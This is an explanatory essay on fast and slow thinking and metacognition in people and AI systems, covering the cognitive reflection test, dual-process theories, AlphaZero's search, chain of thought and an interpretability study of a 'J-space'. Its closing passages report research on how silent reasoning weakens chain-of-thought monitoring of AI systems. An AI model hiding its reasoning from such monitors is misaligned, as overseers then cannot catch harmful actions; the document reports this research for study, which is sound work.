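# Metacognition in AI systems and the distinction between fast and slow thinking

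## Fast and slow thinking, and thinking about thinking, in people

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer feels shaky and deciding to check it. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, mostly in people trying to memorise things. Over roughly the same period, other psychologists developed theories that divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. Güss and Powell (2026) still count this division among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology.

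AI researchers have borrowed the ideas of fast and slow thinking and of metacognition from research on people. They compare a chatbot's immediate reply to fast thinking and its worked-out reasoning to slow thinking, and they often say such machines still lack metacognition. Some argue that a thinker could be quick, patient and good at judging its own answers and still lack deliberate self-reflection, which means stepping back from one's own beliefs, aims or methods to decide whether to keep them. Whether these claims are true depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and their meanings are less settled in the research on people than popular accounts suggest.

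### The lily pond

In 2005 Shane Frederick, who studies decision making, published three short questions called the cognitive reflection test. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How many days does the patch take to cover half the lake?

If a patch doubles in size every day and fills a lake on day 48, it must have filled half the lake the day before, on day 47. People typically think of 24 instead, halving the number of days because the lake is half full. The arithmetic only requires subtracting one, but the question is hard because the wrong answer comes to mind first and seems right.

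On the usual account, 24 comes from fast processing, which psychologists also call System 1 or Type 1, and 47 comes from slow processing, also called System 2 or Type 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013) argue in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that speed does not define the difference, despite the names "fast" and "slow". Both had helped build such theories, and the list of contrasts between the two types had grown until nobody could defend all of it. They kept a few features as definitions and treated the rest, including speed, as features that tend to accompany them.

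| | Type 1 (fast) | Type 2 (slow) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Needs no working memory; runs autonomously | Needs working memory; keeps suppositions apart from beliefs and simulates what would follow |
| Typical correlates | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative, prone to bias | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, more often correct |

Working memory is the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger occurs, without direction from higher-level control. Evans and Stanovich use the term "cognitive decoupling" for the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs, which is useful for checking answers to the lily puzzle. Suppose the lilies covered half the lake on day 24. They would then cover all of it on day 25, but in the puzzle this happens on day 48, so the supposition is false. Anyone who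 reasons this way has to imagine a lake that differs from the one in the puzzle and avoid confusing the two.

Speed does not always go with these features. By published estimates, between 44 and 51% of research participants have seen the cognitive reflection test before. Someone who remembers the lily question can say "47" immediately and without effort, so the answer is correct and, by the definition, Type 1. Someone else may use Type 2 processing, spend two minutes on a formula for exponential growth, and still get it wrong. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from a quick response, and another to blame Type 1 processing for every bias. Fast processing works well when practice has supplied good cues, but badly when the cues are missing or when other people arrange them for their own profit, as supermarkets do when they lay out their floor space.

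Although many of the contrasts are optional, Evans and Stanovich defend the distinction by pointing to experiments that disturb one kind of processing and leave the other alone. In studies of belief bias, participants judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. From the premises that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, participants concluded 71% of the time that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is believable but does not follow. They accepted a valid argument only 56% of the time when its conclusion, that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, was hard to believe. When experimenters impose a deadline, or make people hold something else in memory, logical accuracy falls and belief influences answers more. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the pressure had merely made the task harder, people would have started guessing, which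 would have weakened belief bias as well as logical accuracy.

### From first answer to second thoughts

Evans and Stanovich put the two kinds of processing in sequence, an arrangement Evans named default-interventionist. A problem triggers a fast answer, which becomes the default. Something then either lets it pass or raises a doubt. If a doubt arises, and the person has both the working memory and the inclination to go on, they suppress the default and use slow processing to work out a replacement. This usually does not happen, because working memory is scarce and people are what psychologists call cognitive misers. Evans and Stanovich think that autonomous processes control most behaviour.

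Steven Sloman and others have proposed a rival model in which fast and slow processing start together and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that every fast answer would then have to wait for the slow one before any conflict between them could be detected. Working memory would also be constantly occupied with problems that don't need it.

The default-interventionist model is weakest in explaining what triggers slow thinking. A person who has just thought "24" has no other answer to compare it with. The model therefore has to include a monitor, a process that assesses the fast answer before slow processing has produced anything.

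In a 2010 conference talk, *Instinct vs Reason*, the Canadian psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that people monitor their intuitive judgements through a feeling. People can in theory overturn these judgements by reasoned analysis, but often do not. Thompson's explanation was that a first answer comes with a "feeling of rightness", and that people keep the answer if the feeling is strong and think again if it is weak.

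Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook tested this in experiments published in 2011, using a procedure in which participants answer every problem twice. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like to give a final answer. Experimenters record how long the rethinking lasts and whether the answer changes. To make sure the first answer was the first to come to mind, they ask participants to confirm it, and they often add a deadline or a memory task. Ackerman and Thompson review the results in *Meta-Reasoning* (2017). The stronger the feeling of rightness, the less time people spend rethinking and the less often they change their answer.

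The feeling of rightness seems to come from ease. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a later paper on overconfidence, reports that the 2011 experiments found a robust correlation between faster answers and a stronger feeling of rightness. A version with 104 participants used the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards showing, for instance, A, D, 3 and 7, and are given the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. They must pick the cards that could prove the rule false. Only about one person in ten correctly picks A and 7. Many pick A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. In the experiment, when participants simply picked the cards named in the rule, they answered faster, felt surer and rethought their answers less than when they made other choices.

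A response might be quick only because pressing the key took little time. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) tested this in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* by varying how long it took participants to carry out a response. In two experiments, they found no effect on feelings of rightness or on how much people reflected. Both seem to depend on how quickly the answer forms in the mind. Ackerman and Thompson acknowledge that much of the evidence on ease is correlational, but some experimenters have tested for a causal effect by varying the delay between a problem and a proposed solution.

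So people do monitor their own thinking, and how right an answer feels predicts what they do next. But that feeling does not check whether the answer is correct. Ackerman and Thompson report that answers which come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are, so the tempting wrong answer to the lily question is likely to feel right too. People who fall for such questions are overconfident. Those who answer correctly tend to be even more confident, and *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* suggests a plausible reason, which is that they also thought of the tempting answer and know they saw through it.

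### Metacognition

A feeling of rightness is a judgement about one's own thinking, so it is an example of metacognition. The developmental psychologist John Flavell set out the subject in a 1979 article. He included both lasting knowledge, such as knowing that one is bad with names, and passing experiences, such as sensing that one has not followed the last paragraph. Flavell and Ross later described metacognition as "cognition about cognition".

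Flavell came to metacognition by studying children. Researchers in that tradition asked what children know about how memory works, while experimental psychologists developed ways to measure how well people judge their own memories. *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition* describes how the two lines of research later came together. In a typical task, a child studies pairs of words and estimates, for each pair, the chance of later recalling the second word when shown the first. Koriat and Shitzer-Reichert found that these estimates become more accurate as children get older.

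In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave the field its standard scheme, which has two levels. A person does a task, such as reading, remembering or calculating, at the object level and keeps track of how it is going at the meta level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down.

A student has an evening to learn forty French words. Reading the list and rehearsing it are object-level work. Asking "will I still know this one tomorrow?" is monitoring, and psychologists call the answer a judgement of learning. Returning to the words that felt doubtful, spending longer on them and deciding when to stop are control. *Bounded Rationality in Study Time Allocation* describes a similar self-paced laboratory procedure, in which learners choose which items to study and for how long, and then take a test. Learners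 generally spend more time on the items they find difficult. *When to look at maps in navigation* attributes this to the gap between what they know and what they want to know, which is likely to be widest for those items.

The meta level works from a model of the object level, as *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* points out in applying the scheme to artificial neural networks. Control therefore follows the model even when the model is wrong. For example, a student who thinks words in large type are easier to remember may study the wrong words. *Responsible remembering* gives type size as an example of a cue with little bearing on later recall. Asking learners to report their judgements can also change how they study. *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* reviews work by Mitchum and colleagues, who found that learners' study times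 tracked the difficulty of the items less closely when they had to report judgements of learning.

Ackerman and Thompson extended the scheme from memory to reasoning. They compare monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and can switch the furnace on or off. People judge whether a problem looks solvable before they start, whether their first idea feels right, and how good their current candidate answer is as they work, then make another assessment at the end. Even with this monitoring, they don't necessarily control their reasoning sensibly. They lower their standards as time passes, and will give answers in which they have as little as 20% confidence, although they are free to reply "I don't know".

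Metacognition can be fast or slow. A feeling of rightness accompanies a fast answer, while a student who draws up a revision timetable monitors their learning slowly and deliberately. Theorists have drawn this line in various ways. Nicholas Shea and colleagues separate automatic metacognition from the kind people can put into words, and Stanovich places a goal-setting "reflective mind" above the machinery of slow reasoning.

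### Are there two types at all?

David Melnikoff and John Bargh, two psychologists at Yale, think psychologists should stop dividing thinking into two types. They made the case in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) and restated it the same year in *The Insidious Number Two*. Psychologists commonly sort thinking into the two types by whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. In the second paper, Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that these four features go together, that there is good reason to think they do not, and that the features are themselves incoherent.

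One of their examples comes from the cognitive reflection test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* retells their argument that this first thought is uncontrollable, like other fast thinking, but also intentional, which is supposed to be a feature of slow thinking. It is uncontrollable because no experimenter has found a way to make people think of some other number first, and intentional because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. The lily puzzle presumably works the same way, since a proofreader checking it for spelling mistakes will not think "24".

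Pennycook and colleagues, including De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson, replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* that Melnikoff and Bargh had refuted a theory that current researchers no longer hold. They wrote that a single dichotomy is enough, so the features need not line up. Evans and Stanovich had already used this defence in 2013 against Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who had calculated that six perfectly aligned contrasts would leave 62 of 64 possible combinations empty. Evans and Stanovich doubted that any theory in psychology could satisfy such a strong prediction.

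Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a theory has to make predictions, and that a defining feature can't support any if it correlates with nothing else. They also quoted passages from the defenders' papers that still link speed with other features, such as autonomy or light demands on working memory.

This is a fair complaint about how psychologists write, and even the defenders admit that many researchers and policy experts assume the features align. It is a weaker objection to the 2013 theory, in which a single feature, the need for working memory, has produced a prediction. If sound reasoning on a syllogism needs working memory, then filling up working memory should impair the logic but leave the influence of belief intact, and experiments found this. It is less clear whether explaining the result requires two *types* of process. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary, argues that the default-interventionist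 model ends up looking much like the single-process theory it opposes.

Wim De Neys signed the defenders' reply, but he has since raised a problem separate from the dispute over lists of features. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) asks how a thinker knows when to switch from fast to slow. The traditional answer is that slow processing monitors for conflicts between the fast answer and its own. But to notice a conflict, the thinker must already have worked out the slow answer, so the switch has already happened. Monitoring with a little low-effort thought doesn't solve the problem. If that is enough to catch the mistake, more effortful thought is unnecessary, and if it isn't, the mistake goes unnoticed. A third system that compares the outputs of the other two still has to wait for both. Running fast and slow processing together all the time, as Sloman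 proposes, removes the need for a switch but loses the effort that fast thinking saves. De Neys grants that it is coherent to suppose people never switch unless someone prompts them, but this doesn't account for the people who get to 47 by themselves.

De Neys traces the problem to an assumption he calls exclusivity, which holds that fast processing cannot produce answers like 47. The evidence for it is weak. In experiments where people answer twice, those who end with the correct answer have often given it the first time too, under a deadline and with their memory occupied. Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, found that such constraints lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys concedes that nobody can refute exclusivity outright, because no experiment can rule out brief deliberation before the first answer.

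In the model he sketches instead, a problem can set off several intuitions of different strengths, and doubt arises when the strengths are close. For two intuitions with strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1, he suggests measuring uncertainty as

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

When U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.7, "24" has a strength of 0.9 and "47" a strength of 0.3, so U is 0.4 and the person writes down 24. If years of mathematics have raised the strength of "47" to 0.8, U is 0.9 and the person stops to think. Deliberation changes the strengths. Once the person sees that 24 cannot be right and its strength drops to 0.2, U is back at 0.4 and the deliberation ends. When there is only one intuition, U is lower the stronger that intuition is, and when there is no intuition, U is 1.

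De Neys holds that without a rival intuition, people cannot reliably tell when slow thinking would lead to a different answer. Thompson's experiments suggest that even without a rival, an answer can feel wrong if it comes to mind slowly. That feeling is enough to make people rethink the answer, but it is a poor guide to whether they should.

The idea of a monitor does not depend on the distinction between two types of thinking, because people have to decide when to stop thinking and when to go on however many types there are. De Neys thinks that his argument applies equally to theories with only one kind of process, and Ackerman and Thompson hold the same about the feeling of rightness.

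### Four terms for machines

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far, through all the layers, to a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Later passes can use these steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Given the lily puzzle, a language model might print "47" immediately, while a reasoning model might first write several lines about what the lake looks like on the day before it is full.

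## What counts as fast and slow thinking in an AI system

AI researchers have drawn the line between fast and slow thinking in several places. Some put it between a chatbot's immediate reply and its written reasoning, some between a neural network and a search program that consults the network, and others between neural networks and software that follows explicit rules. Companies that sell language models now let customers turn a "thinking" mode on and off. Which machines count as slow thinkers depends on the distinction used. Evans and Stanovich's defining features (autonomy, the need for working memory, and cognitive decoupling) give a way to compare these distinctions.

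### Networks and search

The comparison works best for programs that play board games. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces their basic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a newer method that samples promising moves instead of trying them all.

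In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber compared two parts of a game-playing system to human fast and slow thinking. A neural network that rates moves without looking ahead corresponds to intuition, and a tree search that works out what would follow each move corresponds to deliberation. Their training method, expert iteration, uses each to improve the other. They applied it to the board game Hex, and DeepMind used much the same method for AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself.

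In AlphaZero, the network takes in a position and outputs a probability P for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search then explores continuations. At each position in its tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result so far of lines that start with the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has neglected.

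Suppose c = 1 and a position has 100 visits. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average result of 0.50, so its score is about 0.57. The network gave move B a probability of only 0.1, but four tries have averaged 0.55, so its score is 0.75. The search therefore tries B next. If B ends up with 70% of the visits, training pushes the network's probability for B from 0.1 towards 0.7. When a similar position comes up later, the network immediately gives B a higher probability, so the search can start from a better guess.

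AlphaZero's search fits the definition of Type 2 processing well. It has to store a tree of positions and results, while the network keeps nothing in memory from one position to the next. The search also works through possible future positions without changing the real board, which is close to cognitive decoupling. However, AlphaZero searches even when the move looks obvious, whereas slow thinking in the default-interventionist model starts only when there is a doubt. The network and the search also don't compete. The search runs the network on each new position, so AlphaZero's slow thinking consists of many fast judgements and a record of how they turned out.

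### Neural networks and symbolic programs

Another school treats neural networks in general as System 1 and reserves System 2 for symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit statements by explicit rules, as theorem provers do. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have called language models a "giant pseudo System 1". Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, tries to ground this intuition in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. In one of the thesis's examples, an AI assistant adding up restaurant receipts gets the small sums right but adds 6 and 58 to get 66. A person might also get a sum like 385 + 493 wrong, but could work through it again once told of the mistake. Riedmiller argues that neural networks learn patterns, which yield quick approximations, and that intelligent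 behaviour also requires a symbolic component that captures structure. Grady Booch and colleagues set out a related programme in 2021, which led to SOFAI, an architecture that chooses between fast and slow solvers.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted neural networks to do slow thinking as well, without a symbolic component. In a 2019 lecture, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", Bengio agreed that the networks of the day mostly did what people do quickly and without awareness, and proposed new architectures and training to go beyond this. The proposal built on Bengio's 2017 idea of a "consciousness prior", in which an attention mechanism selects a few variables from a much larger unconscious state. People can name such variables in words, and reasoning works on a handful of them at a time. Bengio hoped that networks built this way would cope better with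 situations unlike their training data.

Whether software is symbolic is a poor guide to its type of processing. A pocket calculator follows explicit rules and gets 6 + 58 right, but it looks more like Type 1 because it runs whenever someone presses the key and doesn't consider hypotheticals. A theorem prover that assumes the opposite of a claim and derives a contradiction looks like Type 2. Both are accurate and follow explicit rules, but Evans and Stanovich treat these as typical rather than defining features of Type 2. The case for classing neural networks as Type 1 rests largely on mistakes that particular language models made, and later models have stopped making many of them.

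### Forward passes and chains of thought

For language models, fast thinking most commonly means a single forward pass, and slow thinking means a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits the discovery of chain of thought to three groups, who reported in 2021 and 2022 that models do better when prompted to think out loud.

Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski then gave ten OpenAI models the kind of test that Frederick had given people, including a version of the lily puzzle. Reese (2023) describes the results in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*. Fewer than 40% of human participants got such problems right. GPT-3 solved under 5%, and about 80% of its responses were intuitive. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3 wrote out steps every time. Its accuracy rose to about 30%, and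 its intuitive responses fell to about 25%. ChatGPT-4 got nearly 80% right with written steps.

Kosinski explained that these models had no internal loops in which to slow down, and could only "intuit the next word". Writing out intermediate steps gave them another way to slow down. The steps serve as working memory, because later forward passes can use them. They also allow something like cognitive decoupling, since a model can write down a supposition, work out what follows from it, and reject it.

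A forward pass produces each token of a chain of thought, using the same network and the same kind of computation that it would use to answer immediately. Much as in AlphaZero, there are only fast steps and a place to keep their results, with no second system that takes over when the problem gets hard. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* takes a similar view of people. This view is compatible with Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing, which depends on whether a process needs working memory, not on whether it has its own machinery. By that definition, a chain of thought can be Type 2 even though the production of each token, taken alone, looks like Type 1.

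Written steps count as slow thinking only if the answer depends on them. A model that has memorised the answer to the lily puzzle can still write a paragraph of algebra before giving it. That looks like slow thinking, but it isn't if the model would have given the same answer whatever the paragraph contained.

In the 2023 tests, the researchers had to ask GPT-3 to show its algebra, whereas reasoning models now write chains of thought unprompted. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, when pretrained models in a project called RLSlow learned to form their own chains of thought. The cognitive reflection test is also much less useful for testing language models now. Even in 2023, ChatGPT did better than people when the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning. Kosinski suggested that its intuitions may be better than ours. It may also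 have learned the trick from its training text, where such puzzles are common, in which case it resembles participants who have seen the test before.

Developers have since turned the distinction into a product setting. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys their documentation. Google offers a thinking mode, while Anthropic offers an effort setting and an adaptive option that lets the model determine whether and how much to think for each request. Most people encounter the distinction in this form, but it matches the definitions least well. An effort setting mainly changes how much text a model produces before its answer, and therefore how long the user waits and what the answer costs. Those are matters of speed, which Evans and Stanovich left out of the definition. Models can still work through a problem step by step in the answer itself when in quick mode, or produce three paragraphs of thinking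 about a greeting when in thinking mode.

### Two styles of answering

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to train fast and slow thinking into separate copies of the same model. They started from ten biases that Daniel Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, such as anchoring and overconfidence. An expert wrote one question for each bias, with an intuitive answer and a considered one. GPT-4o expanded these into 2,000 questions, and the expert checked and revised about a fifth of the responses. For example, the fast answer to "Do you believe you will ace the interview?" is a confident yes, and the slow answer recommends preparing. The slow answers were much longer at first, so the team had GPT-4o adjust the two sets to similar average lengths, about 82 and 84 tokens.

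The team then trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one kind of answer over the other, using two methods that learn from pairs of answers, DPO and SimPO. They tested the models on ten benchmarks: six of arithmetic, two of symbol manipulation and two of common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of them for Llama trained with DPO.

| Benchmark | Trained on fast answers | Unmodified | Trained on slow answers |
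|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 80.8 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 77.2 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.8 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 68.2 | 67.6 | 60.9 |

Training on slow answers helped with arithmetic, which is surprising given that the training questions were about job interviews and diets. Training on fast answers helped with common sense, but only by 1.4 and 0.7 points. The largest effects depended on the training method. With SimPO, the fast-trained Llama lost 3.3 points on SingleEq instead of 13.5, and the slow-trained one lost 0.2 points on StrategyQA instead of 6.7.

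Ziabari and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is not always best. Their experiment supports this for the two models tested, but it probably did not separate two types of *thinking*. The fast and slow training answers were short essays of equal length that differed in the attitude they expressed, and nothing suggests that one kind took more working memory to write. The slow-trained models did, however, write more when asked to finalise their answers, use more hedging words, and give lower probabilities to the tokens they produced. They may have learned to elaborate and to delay committing to an answer, which helps with arithmetic and sometimes hurts on other tasks.

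The team also trained seven models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer, from one-eighth slow to seven-eighths slow. Accuracy changed steadily across the mixtures, and the team describes fast and slow as the ends of a spectrum. The averages fit that description, but they would change just as steadily if each model had two distinct ways of answering and the mixture only affected how often it used each.

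### Turning slow reasoning into fast responding

Expert iteration trains a network to produce immediately what the search took many steps to find. DeepMind measured how well this works in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the full program scored 5,185 and the network without search scored 3,055. The early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui scored 3,144, but it used search. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned enough from the slow search to play at a professional's level without it, though adding search still raised the score by more than 2,000 points.

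In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta had a language model answer questions by a slow procedure, such as rewording each question before answering it. They kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the model to give the final answer directly. This worked for several procedures but failed for chain-of-thought reasoning on school mathematics.

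Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber had more success with arithmetic in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) by gradually removing the written steps. They first trained a model to multiply with written working. Then they deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, trained the model further, and repeated this until only the question and answer remained. A version of GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Models trained without working from the start could not multiply numbers longer than four digits.

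These results make it hard to assign a *task* to System 1 or System 2. Nine-digit multiplication required written working at the start of training but not at the end. People show the same shift when they learn their times tables, and Evans and Stanovich allow for it by holding that practice can make a process autonomous. De Neys's doubts about exclusivity support the same conclusion. If fast processing can come to produce answers that once took deliberation, a correct answer isn't evidence that a person or AI system has just deliberated.

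A model that learns to skip reasoning steps may give a learned answer where it no longer applies. For example, a model trained on puzzles about a lily patch that doubles in size each day might learn to answer "one day earlier" when asked when the patch covered half the lake. If the patch instead triples each day and fills the lake on day 48, it covers only a third of the lake on day 47, so the learned answer is wrong. Working through the steps again would reveal the error.

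### Slow thinking without written steps

When a model stops writing out its steps, it may have learned a shortcut that skips them, or it may be carrying them out inside the network. We can't tell which from accuracy alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports finding intermediate steps inside Anthropic's Claude models that appear in neither the question nor the answer.

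As a language model processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers, a vector, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. The researchers calculated how a small change in this vector at one layer would affect the vector in the final layer, which determines the model's output. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector for that token or a later one. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores, as the model does with its final layer, gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce now or later. The averaging separates what a model is generally able to say from what it is about to say in one particular text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They call the set of states made up of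 a few such word patterns the J-space.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs, and that the swaps did not work merely because the spider pattern already contained some of the "8" pattern. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

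The J-space typically holds about 25 active word patterns and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, yet it has a disproportionate influence on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the representation of the intermediate concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

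The model can also hold something in the J-space while doing another task. Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens as it copied the sentence. This resembles the human ability to keep a thought separate from the task at hand, though the test did not require the model to entertain anything it would otherwise treat as false.

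Other interventions separated flexible from automatic processing. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish pattern with the French one. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Line lengths gave a similar result. The model can break lines at the right column with no numbers showing in the lens, and changing the numbers in its J-space does not move the breaks. When the model is asked how long a line is, numbers do appear, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

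Then the researchers suppressed the ten most active patterns at every token, across a range of layers. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from passages about as well as before. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold, so a chain of thought and the J-space seem able to store some of the same information.

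Suppressing the J-space is the closest equivalent in a language model to the experiments in which psychologists load people's working memory and see which abilities remain. As in people, interfering with a small store damages one kind of processing and largely spares another. Both kinds occur within a single forward pass, so it is too simple to treat the whole pass as fast thinking. The division differs somewhat from the human one, because suppression also impairs translation and the recall of trivia, which a fluent bilingual or a keen quizzer does with little effort. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, it would be true by definition, and not a finding, that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens,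 and it may miss others. In a test that swapped countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

The study is named after global workspace theory, which holds that people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it from a small shared store to many specialised processes. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the theory, and Lionel Naccache note several close similarities between Claude's workspace and the human one. One difference is that the brain's broadcast relies on signals that loop back, while Claude's runs in one direction through the layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. Bengio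 had wanted to build in a small set of nameable variables for reasoning, and something similar seems to have developed in an ordinary language model. Anthropic acknowledges that these findings don't settle whether Claude has experiences.

The problems in these experiments are easy, but models can now solve much harder ones without writing anything down. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on mathematics without written working and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes at most for earlier models. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model took, and they don't show how far it followed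 the same steps as a student would. But the results show that models don't need to write out their working to solve some problems that people can only solve slowly.

The institute was interested because developers often use one AI system to read another's reasoning and catch it before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, outsiders may not see it. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning and a token count, but not the text itself.

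Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining normally aims to lower perplexity, so developers improve reasoning without a chain of thought even if they don't intend to. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link and urges all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

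Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also help. A model can do more silent computation if its vectors run through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Such "looped" models have the kind of internal loop that Kosinski found missing in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one of them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two models from a looped family called Ouro, and increased the number of loops per token from four to eight. On most tasks, the models still wrote about as much as before.

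## Self-monitoring: how well an AI system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A long chain of thought can still end in a wrong answer, so people who rely on a model need a way to know which of its answers to trust. The model can help by monitoring its answers and giving each a confidence score. Researchers judge these scores in two main ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

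### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

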